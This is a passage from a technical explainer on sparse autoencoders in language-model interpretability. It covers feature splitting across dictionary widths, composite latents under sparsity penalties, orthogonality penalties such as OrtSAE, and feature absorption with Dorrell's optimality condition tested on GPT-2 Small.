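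The nearest neighbour can also be misleading in the other direction, because several narrow latents can together reconstruct one wide latent. Three narrow latents at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.41 to the wide latent, would together cover half of its squared length, which is the break-even point in the simple case above. This may partly explain why the switch came at 0.4 in Gemma Scope, where the narrower SAE has 21 times as many latents as the smallest GPT-2 one. A latent with a best cosine of 0.5 counts as novel in the GPT-2 experiment but as a reconstruction latent in the Gemma Scope one, so the share of novel latents in the two models can't be compared directly.

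One latent that does look new is active on the phrase "make sure". Its three nearest neighbours in the 768-wide SAE are a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and one for protection and privacy (0.30). None of them is a plausible parent. Leask and colleagues compared the average squared error of both SAEs on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active and where it isn't:

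| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on the "make sure" inputs, so these inputs are hard to reconstruct in general. But the gap between the SAEs grows from 0.48 to 0.77, which suggests that the narrow one is missing something specific. Averaging over all 657 novel latents gives a similar pattern. This average would be more convincing alongside the same calculation for reconstruction latents, because the gap might grow on any input where the wide SAE has a specialized latent.

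*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that only a third of the latents are novel when the width doubles. However, if every narrow latent keeps at least one counterpart, at most half of the wide dictionary can be novel. A third of the wide dictionary equals two-thirds of the added latents. In the step from 768 to 1,536, the 657 novel latents amount to 86% of the 768 added. By this crude accounting, most of the new capacity in that step went to directions that the narrow SAE lacked, and fairly little to finer versions of the old ones.

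### From 768 latents to 12,288

Leask and colleagues used stitching to move step by step through five of their eight GPT-2 dictionaries. At each doubling they first inserted the novel latents, which raised L0 because they removed nothing to make room. They then swapped the connected groups, which lowered L0 on average because the wider SAE uses fewer active latents to represent similar information. These are the figures for the five original SAEs:

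| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.958 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means it predicts no better than when the average activation vector replaces the activations. The score rises at every step, so the wider SAEs preserve more of what the model uses to predict text. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, loss recovered also generally rises between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents for all the designs covered. But most of those designs became worse at keeping different concepts apart as they grew wider.

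The swaps' effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues found that both insertions and swaps lowered it on average along this path, but most swaps raised it slightly when measured individually. The two findings may be compatible, because a wide SAE's latents were trained alongside its novel latents and may reconstruct less accurately without them. Inserting all 657 novel latents into the narrowest SAE lowers its error by almost 10%, to about 2.45. The error of the 1,536-wide SAE is 2.22, so the swaps must provide roughly half of the improvement. Taken together, the reconstruction latents therefore describe what the narrowest SAE already covered more accurately as well as more sparsely.

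The rise in L0 also makes the novel latents harder to judge, because a dictionary can usually lower its error by using more latents at once, even if those latents represent nothing new. An extreme example is the combined dictionary mentioned earlier, whose decoder directions the researchers retrained after collecting the novel latents. With 40,214 latents, it has a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But a version with 10,485 latents has an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. A fairer test would compare each hybrid with an SAE of the original width, trained with a smaller penalty weight $\lambda$ so that its L0 matches the hybrid's.

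The wider SAEs offer a partial check because their L0 hardly changes. Between 6,144 and 12,288 latents, L0 rises by only 0.1 while the error falls by about 10%. Between 12,288 and 49,152 latents, L0 drops from 43.9 to 42.4, and the error still falls from 1.46 to 1.21. The extra width must be responsible for the drop in error, but the added latents could represent new subjects or old ones in more detail. An SAE that chooses 44 latents out of 12,288 can distinguish more vectors than one that chooses 44 out of 6,144, so narrower latents alone could lower the error.

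Part of the error also seems not to shrink with width. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths with similar L0. Wide SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as narrow ones, and a constant multiple of a narrow SAE's error on each token predicted much of the wide SAE's error. They then split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation vector can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the remainder stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. They suspect that the concepts a wider SAE would add are mostly in the predictable part. If this trend continues at greater widths, SAEs will fail to capture some of what the model represents, however many latents they have.

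Most of the stitching results come from one layer of GPT-2 Small, where each activation vector has 768 entries. The narrowest SAE has only one latent per entry, so it would be surprising if it missed nothing. The same two categories of latent appear in other models, though. Leask and colleagues could also move smoothly between Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters. The workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* covers a third model, Pythia-410M. These models are all small by current standards, and the SAEs are far narrower than the widest in use.

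### How common a concept has to be

The best evidence on much wider dictionaries is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton and colleagues found examples of both kinds of change in Claude 3 Sonnet. The San Francisco latent mentioned earlier splits into two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. The two wider dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, while none of the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

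They also checked which concepts had their own latent. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely count, while one for mid-century physicists such as Feynman would not.

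Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but a search of the 34M dictionary found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not.

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency relates to whether it has its own latent, using 100 to 200 each of elements, cities, animals and foods. They picked concepts with one-word names and estimated how common each was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. The estimate is rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. For all four types, the wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents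 in use. From their counts of dead latents, this frequency works out at a little less than one in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the 4M and one in 12 million for the 34M. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

This rule helps predict which concepts will get their own latents, but the test doesn't distinguish a rare-element latent that is entirely new from one that is a child of a broader latent for chemical elements. The absence of a latent is also weak evidence that information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. The 34M dictionary might also represent some of the missing boroughs through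 combinations of more general latents. Stitching would help because it measures what the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct instead of checking whether a single latent matches the concept.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain why frequency matters so much with a simple model in which training distributes a fixed number of latents among concepts. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a loss of 1 whenever the concept appears. With one latent, it can reconstruct the concept perfectly, and the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and a second latent for the same concept doesn't reduce it further. The loss is lowest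 when each of the $N$ most common concepts gets one of the $N$ latents, so in this model extra width only adds new concepts.

The result changes if a common concept varies continuously, like the time of day. More latents might then keep improving the description of that one concept, each covering a smaller part of its range. In one simulation with a single such concept, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts because most of its latents represented the continuous one. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real SAEs, but they did find a reason to doubt it. When their artificial concepts varied in strength as well as position, adding latents soon stopped helping.

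The idea that common concepts come first also predicts that latents found at one width will persist at greater widths. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every wider SAE, with the width doubling at each step. So most latents in a fairly narrow SAE seem to persist as the width grows, although many latents do change.

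Templeton and colleagues could not separate a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text from its frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, because the two were so similar. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text, and any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The embedding model stayed the same, so the differences suggest that the SAE's training text strongly influences which concepts get latents.

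Peng and colleagues also predicted that a parent latent lost to splitting should return once the SAE is wide enough to hold both the parent and its children. In three hierarchies, of word prefixes, places and species, they found that recovery at every level was highest in one of the two widest SAEs. In some cases the parents became harder to find as the SAE grew and then reappeared. If this holds more generally, comparing only two widths could make a temporary loss look permanent. But the prediction depends on choosing a suitable L0, which the theory sets by the number of concepts that make up each activation vector, and nobody knows that number for a real model.

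## Why a sparsity penalty rewards latents for combinations

In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the only good use for a spare latent is to represent the next most common concept. Till (2024) pointed out in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the latent could instead represent two common concepts occurring together. The sparsity penalty can make this the better choice. If that happens often, a wide SAE will have many composite latents, such as one for blue squares, while some rarer concepts have no latent.

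Till assumes that the model has basic directions, each representing one concept, that affect its later computation and can't be divided into simpler ones. These directions are close to orthogonal, because overlap causes interference, and several can be present in the same activation vector. Till also assumes that the SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, that its loss penalizes activations, and that its encoder can distinguish two concepts together from either one alone.

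The concepts don't need to be related. If two independent concepts are each present on 10% of inputs, both will be present on 1% by chance. Whether that is often enough for the combination to get its own latent depends on the loss.

### The loss for two concepts

Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" by orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and a blue square produces the activation vector $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. With a latent for each concept, the SAE reconstructs this vector using two activations of 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2. A composite latent for blue squares has the decoder direction $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$, since decoder directions must have length one. It reconstructs the same vector with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so L1 falls to about 1.41 and L0 to 1.

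The penalty also shrinks activations, which changes the comparison slightly. If the input has length $a$ along a latent's direction, the loss from that direction is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. This is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$. The lowest losses on a blue square are therefore

$$\text{separate: } 2\lambda-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}, \qquad \text{composite: } \sqrt{2}\,\lambda-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

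With $\lambda=0.2$, these are 0.38 and 0.273, so the composite saves about 0.107 each time the two concepts occur together.

Now suppose the SAE has latents for blue and square and one spare latent, and a rare third concept is at right angles to both. Without a latent for the third concept, the squared error is 1 whenever it occurs. With one, the loss is 0.19, a reduction of 0.81, or $(1-\lambda/2)^2$ in general. This is much more than a composite latent for blue and square reduces the loss each time the pair occurs. But the average loss also depends on frequency, so the composite latent reduces it more once the pair is over about 7.6 times as common as the third concept. If blue and square are independent and each present on 10% of inputs, this happens when the third concept is rarer than about one input in 760.

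The break-even ratio falls from about 16 at $\lambda=0.1$ to 2.4 at $\lambda=0.5$. A smaller penalty therefore helps the rare concept, but it also weakens the pressure that makes SAE latents interpretable. Till doubted that any value of $\lambda$ gives enough sparsity without composites, and pointed out that Bricken and colleagues found splitting everywhere despite trying several values. This finding supports Till's doubt only if composites cause the splitting, which is disputed.

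### What the encoder has to do

The composite saves nothing if the blue and square latents stay active alongside it. The SAE needs an encoder that silences both of them on blue squares, and a commenter under Till's post wrote one out. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of blue and square in the input. Scaled for decoder directions of length one, the three activations are

$$f_{\text{blue}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad f_{\text{square}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \quad f_{\text{both}}=\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

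When only blue is present at strength 1, only the blue latent is active. When blue and square are both present at strength 1, the first two expressions are zero and the composite is active at $\sqrt{2}$. The blue latent still adds the blue direction to the reconstruction, but it now responds to "blue and not square". This is possible only because the encoder and decoder are separate matrices.

The encoder works less well when strengths vary. If blue is present alone at 1.5, the composite is also active, at 0.71, and the reconstruction has blue at 2.0 and square at 0.5. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem in general. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. A vector with blue at 0.75 and square at 0.75 lies halfway between blue alone at 1.5 and square alone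 at 1.5, so any flat boundary that excludes both of those also excludes the blue square. A composite can be cleanly separated only when the two concepts together are stronger than either ever is alone.

A single composite direction also fits less well when the concepts' strengths vary. If the strengths of blue and square add up to 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the composite alone has a lower loss than the two separate latents until one concept is about 1.6 times as strong as the other. Beyond that ratio, adding composites with other proportions may lower the loss. Till expected a wider SAE to use its extra latents this way, for several mixtures of the same two concepts, while still not representing the rare concept. In practice, the silencing may be incomplete. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) reports that when the relative strengths of co-occurring concepts vary, the latent for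 one of them sometimes stays weakly active.

### Three colours and three shapes

The encoder's task is easier when concepts come in sets of alternatives. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), in which every input has one of each. An SAE can represent these inputs with six latents, two active at a time, or replace them with nine latents for the combinations, one active at a time. At $\lambda=0.2$ and equal strengths, moving from six latents to nine reduces the loss by 0.107 on every input.

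Here the encoder can detect a blue square by adding blue and square and subtracting a large multiple of every other colour and shape. A blue circle then gives a negative number, even if its blue is very strong, because circle is subtracted. The encoder needs no threshold, so varying strengths do much less harm than when blue can occur without any shape.

In general, $n$ colours and $m$ shapes need $n+m$ separate latents or $nm$ composites. For two colours and two shapes, both numbers are 4, so the composites are better even without extra width. Ten of each need 20 separate latents or 100 composites, and a hundred of each need 200 or 10,000. Each composite also becomes rarer as the sets grow, so it is less likely to get a spare latent. We should therefore expect a narrow SAE to learn separate latents for large sets and a wider one to replace them with composites, starting with the most common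 pairs.

When SAEs of different widths are compared, this looks like feature splitting. Latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles replace the blue latent, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The square latent is also replaced, and the blue square latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the blue latent and the square latent. A family graph with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore connect all fifteen latents in one group. Leask and colleagues found latents in their wider GPT-2 SAEs that closely resemble several latents in a narrower one, and they took this as support for the composite argument.

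Till explained the many latents for "the" in the same way. If a model has separate directions for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, a narrow SAE might combine the first two, and a wider one might combine all three. Combining all three reduces L1 from 2.41 to 1.73 on text about topology. Topology always comes with mathematics, and this nesting has its own effects. The narrow latents would then look like summaries of the wide ones, as Bricken and colleagues observed, even though the model has only the three basic directions.

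The same observations would fit a model that really has a direction for "the" in topology. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from Apollo Research, argues that we can't settle such cases from a layer's activations. If later layers read colour and shape separately, those are the model's concepts, but an SAE with four latents for two colours and two shapes will still learn the combinations. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably won't change this, because the combinations give the sparser and shorter description. We could design an SAE that favours separate colours and shapes, but we would have to know in advance that this was the right structure.

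### SAEs without an L1 penalty

The arithmetic above depends on the L1 penalty, which many recent SAEs don't have. If the loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent instead, as in a JumpReLU SAE, a composite saves a full $\lambda$ per joint occurrence. At $\lambda=0.2$ that is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the rare concept, so the pair only has to be four times as common. (The two kinds of $\lambda$ are not on the same scale, so this doesn't show that JumpReLU SAEs learn more composites.)

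In a TopK SAE, the reward for composites comes from lower reconstruction error instead. Suppose $k$ is 2 and an input contains three concepts at strength 1. With separate latents, the SAE can reconstruct only two of them, leaving a squared error of 1. With a composite for two of the concepts and a latent for the third, it can reconstruct all three. The composite doesn't reduce the error on inputs with two concepts or fewer. But when the limit on active latents matters, it can reduce the loss as much per occurrence as a latent for a missing concept, whereas under the L1 penalty it reduced the loss by about an eighth as much.

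Measurements on language models suggest that composites survive without an L1 penalty. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained a small second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, with a quarter as many latents and four active at a time. Their composition rate is the share of the variance in those directions that the second SAE can reconstruct, so a high rate means that many directions are mixtures of a few shared ones. At layer 20, the rate for a ReLU SAE was 0.53 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. For a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, it was 0.49 and 0.46. Decoder directions can also share components because the model's own directions do, so the rate is only an indirect measure of composites.

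### Tests in toy models

In an artificial network, researchers know the concepts in advance, so they can check directly whether an SAE finds them. In a reply to Till, Glen Taggart posted a small example with orthogonal concepts in which the SAE learned none of them separately. He presented it as proof that composites are possible, but not as enough to show that they occur in larger models.

Anders, Neo and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (March 2024). Each input contained one concept from each of two pairs, such as two colours and two shapes. Their toy network had only two hidden dimensions and stored the members of each pair in opposite directions, with the colours along one axis and the shapes along the other. The SAEs trained on this plane mostly learned diagonal directions, each combining a colour with a shape.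 This happened for almost all the learning rates and penalty weights they tried, and even more cleanly when the strengths of the colour and the shape varied independently.

Commenters disputed the interpretation. When both strengths are always equal, every input lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural description of the data. One commenter showed that the diagonals are also the main directions of variation when the strengths vary independently. Anders accepted this analysis and said that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features when the strengths were always equal. The experiment confirms that the loss favours composites in the two-by-two case, but composites need no extra latents there.

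In another experiment by Anders and colleagues, 75% of inputs contained a single concept. The SAEs found the separate concepts more often, though not reliably. In this plane, an SAE with only the four diagonal latents needs two of them to represent a colour alone, with a total activation of 1.41 instead of 1. If all strengths are equal, the diagonals therefore have the lower average L1 only while fewer than about 59% of inputs contain a single concept, and varying the strengths lowers that figure. At 75%, separate latents should be better, so the loss doesn't explain the remaining composites. Till commented that many of the SAEs seemed not to have minimised their own training loss, possibly because networks with so few parameters get stuck. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to have less trouble.

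*Broken Latents* (2024), by Till and a co-author who posts as chanind, provides a cleaner test of independent concepts. They trained an SAE with eight latents on four orthogonal concepts in 20 dimensions, each present independently with probability 0.2 and at strength 1. The SAE learned all four concepts. Of the four spare latents, two died, one duplicated an existing latent, and one became a composite of two concepts that was active alone when both were present, which happens by chance on 4% of inputs.

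This confirms the main prediction, including the silencing of the separate latents. But the other two concepts also occur together on 4% of inputs, and a composite latent for them would have lowered the loss in the same way. The SAE didn't learn one, even though it had unused latents. So training doesn't always find the dictionary with the lowest loss.

Till and chanind then repeated the experiment with a tied SAE, in which the encoder and decoder use the same directions. It learned the four concepts exactly and its other latents died, presumably because a tied latent can't have blue as its decoder direction while responding to "blue and not square". But tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 still had latents with similar problems, and in toy networks with more concepts than latents, tied SAEs mixed concepts that always occurred together.

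### Penalizing similar directions

Till proposed a more direct remedy, a loss term that penalizes the cosine similarity between decoder directions. A composite latent for blue squares has a cosine of 0.71 with the blue and square latents, so it would be penalized, while a latent for an unrelated rare concept would not. The penalty has to apply to the decoder because the encoder rows for "blue and not square" and "blue and square" can already be orthogonal. Till also noted that the penalty should make reconstruction much worse if the model's own directions are far from orthogonal, which would count against the idea.

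One commenter found that the decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE were much more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions were. Another trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. Without a penalty, it had a reconstruction score of 0.846 and an L0 of about 17. With a penalty based on the average and maximum cosine similarities, the score was 0.828 and L0 about 18. The penalty changed both measures only slightly, but the commenter didn't check whether it had removed any composite latents. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) later criticized Till's proposal for lacking a formal statement and empirical support.

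The penalty can also fail to discourage composites at all. Anders and colleagues added it to their toy SAEs and it didn't help, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four true directions. When they used absolute values of the cosines, some latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there, because moving one to a useful position would first have raised the penalty.

Comparing every pair of latents is also expensive in a wide SAE. Korznikov and colleagues made it practical by dividing the latents at random into chunks at every training step and comparing only latents in the same chunk. Their penalty is

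$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\in C(i),\,j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2$$

where $C(i)$ is the chunk that contains latent $i$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With 65,536 latents in eight chunks, this needs an eighth of the comparisons. Squaring means that close neighbours cost much more than slightly similar ones. In the colour and shape example, each of the nine composites has a nearest neighbour at 0.5. If all of them were in one chunk, the penalty would be $0.25\gamma$, so $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.43 before the six separate latents had the lower total loss.

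They added the penalty to BatchTopK SAEs, with $\gamma$ at 0.25, and called the result OrtSAE. At layer 12 of Gemma 2, with an L0 of 70, absorption fell by 65% but the composition rate by only 15%. The effect on composition was larger at layer 20 of both models, about 31%:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Mean cosine to nearest latent | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 |
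| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 |

OrtSAE's reconstruction is hardly worse, so by Till's test, near-orthogonal directions are a reasonable assumption. The fall in the composition rate is weaker evidence, because a penalty that pushes directions apart makes them harder to rebuild from a few shared ones, which would lower the rate even if the penalty removed no composites. A more informative example is a BatchTopK latent that Korznikov and colleagues found, which was active only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. Till's argument predicts this, though Korznikov and colleagues were looking for latents that could be decomposed this way. The gains on practical tasks were modest. OrtSAE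 was better than BatchTopK at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier and about equal at finding latents for given concepts.

Several later methods also try to keep latents distinct. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared overlaps between decoder directions to the loss of a TopK SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes each top-level latent's encoder row to be orthogonal to the other top-level latents' decoder directions, which greatly reduced the number of dead latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) criticizes OrtSAE for treating all pairs of latents alike. It penalizes a direction only to the extent that a second SAE can rebuild it from a few others, which is closer to the definition of a composite. *C²R* (2026) notes that a uniform penalty can destroy latents for rare concepts early in training, which would defeat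 one of Till's purposes. It penalizes activations instead, and reports further improvement when the two penalties are combined.

Any penalty on similarity also risks separating directions that the model keeps close together. Till acknowledged that too strong a penalty could prevent an SAE from finding concepts with such directions. The penalty also makes splitting harder to trace with methods that match latents by decoder direction. For example, 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. Some of the unmatched OrtSAE latents may represent concepts that BatchTopK missed, but others may represent concepts it also found, with directions that the penalty has moved.

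## What the objective does to general and specific concepts

Two concepts are nested when the specific one occurs only on inputs where the general one also occurs. Labrador and dog are nested, while blue and square can each occur without the other. Giving a composite of two independent concepts, such as "blue square", its own latent reduces the sparsity penalty but takes up a latent that a rarer concept could have used. For nested concepts, the same reduction requires no extra latents.

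### Dogs and labradors

Suppose a model represents "dog" by a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ and "labrador" by a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ at right angles to it. A labrador produces the activation vector $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, and any other dog produces $\mathbf{u}$. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each concept, with directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. An alternative keeps the first direction but silences that latent on labradors, and gives the second latent the direction $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

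| | "Dog" and "labrador" | "Dog but not labrador" and "labrador" |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 2 | 2 |
| Activations on another dog | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on a labrador | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Lowest loss on another dog | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lowest loss on a labrador | 0.38 | 0.273 |

The second dictionary lowers the loss by 0.107 on every labrador, as the composite did on every blue square. Blue squares needed a third latent, because blue and square also occur separately. But every labrador is a dog, so $\mathbf{v}$ never occurs alone and doesn't need its own latent. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss no matter how rare labradors are.

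The encoder's task is also easier than for blue squares. The labrador latent only has to respond to $\mathbf{v}$, and the dog latent only has to subtract a large enough multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to be inactive on labradors. Training can also reach this solution gradually. Suppose the labrador latent's direction is proportional to $\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}$, and the dog latent's activation on a labrador is $1-\delta$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the sum of the two activations, $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases.

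This is a version of a proof by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*. They also found the effect in an SAE with four latents, trained on four orthogonal concepts. When the concepts were independent, each got its own latent. When one concept could occur only together with another, the general concept's latent did not fire on inputs containing the specific concept, and the specific latent's direction included both concepts. The other two latents were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

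### A condition for an optimal dictionary

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a more general condition that any optimal dictionary must meet. The derivation uses the L1 loss and unit-length decoder directions. It leaves out the encoder, so each input's activations can take whatever non-negative values make the loss lowest.

At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. Suppose the dog latent's activation falls on every input by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labrador latent's activation, and the labrador latent's direction tilts towards the dog direction to keep the reconstruction the same. The dog latent's average activation falls by $\varepsilon\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the labrador latent's average activation. The labrador latent's average rises by $\varepsilon c\bar f$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, because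 scaling the tilted direction back to length one requires a larger activation. L1 therefore falls by $\varepsilon(1-c)\bar f$.

The change runs into trouble if the labrador latent is ever active while the dog latent is not, because it would push the dog latent's activation below zero. Adding a constant to the dog latent's activation on every input solves this, and the SAE's own constant vector can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. But the constant raises L1. It has to be $\varepsilon$ times the labrador latent's highest activation on inputs where the dog latent is inactive. If this costs less than the change saves, the dictionary isn't optimal. For any two latents $a$ and $b$, an optimal dictionary therefore needs

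$$\max_{\mathbf{x}:\,f_a(\mathbf{x})=0}\frac{f_b(\mathbf{x})}{\bar f_b}\;\ge\;1-\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{d}_b$$

Each input can be plotted as a point, with the dog latent's activation on the horizontal axis and the labrador latent's on the vertical axis. The condition concerns only the points on the vertical axis, where the dog latent is inactive. If the two latents were independent, some of these points would be at many times the labrador latent's average activation, and the condition would hold easily. If labrador is nested in dog, the only point on the vertical axis is the origin, so the left side is zero and the condition can hold only if the two latents have identical directions. A latent that is active only when another is active therefore can't be part of an optimum, unless the two are effectively the same latent.

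The same argument run in reverse, by adding a little of one latent's activation to the other, rules out two latents with similar directions that are never inactive together. With more than two latents, the changes can involve all of them at once. Dorrell's full condition is that for every latent $a$ there are weights $y_{\mathbf{x}}\ge 0$, adding up to one over the inputs where $a$ is inactive, such that

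$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}:\,f_a(\mathbf{x})=0} y_{\mathbf{x}}\,\frac{f_b(\mathbf{x})}{\bar f_b}\;=\;1-\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{d}_b\quad\text{for every latent } b$$

The same weights have to work for every $b$, so a dictionary can pass for each pair and still fail as a whole.

### Two ways to make latents mutually exclusive

Latents that are never active together can meet this condition easily. Suppose latent $b$ is active at a steady strength on a fraction $q_b$ of inputs. On those inputs its activation is $1/q_b$ times its average, so those inputs must get a total weight of $q_b(1-\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{d}_b)$. The rest of the weight can go to inputs where no latent is active, so the condition holds as long as these weights sum to at most one. If the directions are at right angles, this is true whenever some inputs activate none of the latents. The condition is even easier to meet for breed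 latents, because their directions share the dog component and so have positive cosines.

An SAE can represent nested concepts, such as dogs and dog breeds, with mutually exclusive latents by splitting or by absorption. In splitting, it has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it keeps a dog latent, but that latent is active only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. The two are equivalent under the loss, and Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

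Absorption is harder to notice than a clean split when reading a dictionary. After a clean split, each latent has a natural description, and it is obvious that no single latent covers dogs. After absorption, the dog latent's strongest examples are all dogs, so it looks general, and only a search for dogs it misses would reveal the gap. Splitting is by definition a relation between two dictionaries, but absorption can be found within one, by showing that a seemingly general latent does not activate on some inputs where its concept is present and that a more specific latent supplies the general concept's direction on those inputs.

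### The condition in GPT-2 Small

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, trained on web text. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the roughly 65,000 test tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs at a cutoff of 0.2%. A partial search of larger sets, with up to 100 latents, also found no violations.

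To show that the test can fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to data unlike its training data:

| Test data | Pairs violating the condition |
|---|---|
| Layer 8, web text or English Wikipedia | None |
| Layers 7 and 9 | None |
| Layer 6 | 22 |
| Layer 4 | 146 |
| Layer 10 | 3 |
| Layer 8, French or German Wikipedia, or code | Some |

The violations seem to come from latents that become active almost everywhere on unfamiliar data. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so often that grammar latents are active only when it is. On web text, one of those grammar latents was active 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent was inactive for 2,115 of them. Similarly, 18 of the 22 violations at layer 6 involve the same parent latent, which was active on every token in the first 40 positions of a text.

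The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of pairs. As Dorrell points out, a pair can pass if the child is active without its parent on just one token. If the two latents are at right angles and the child is normally active at a steady strength on 0.5% of tokens, one activation without the parent at a two-hundredth of the usual strength is enough. An SAE could therefore pass with many pairs that are nested for practical purposes. The 0.5% cutoff also excludes about 85% of the latents, including the rarest, and specific concepts such as "labrador" are usually rare.

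Dorrell also notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they describe dictionary learning in general rather than any particular encoder, and that the test covered only pairs and some larger sets. So the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the SAE is close to an optimum.

### Telling the two apart in spelling

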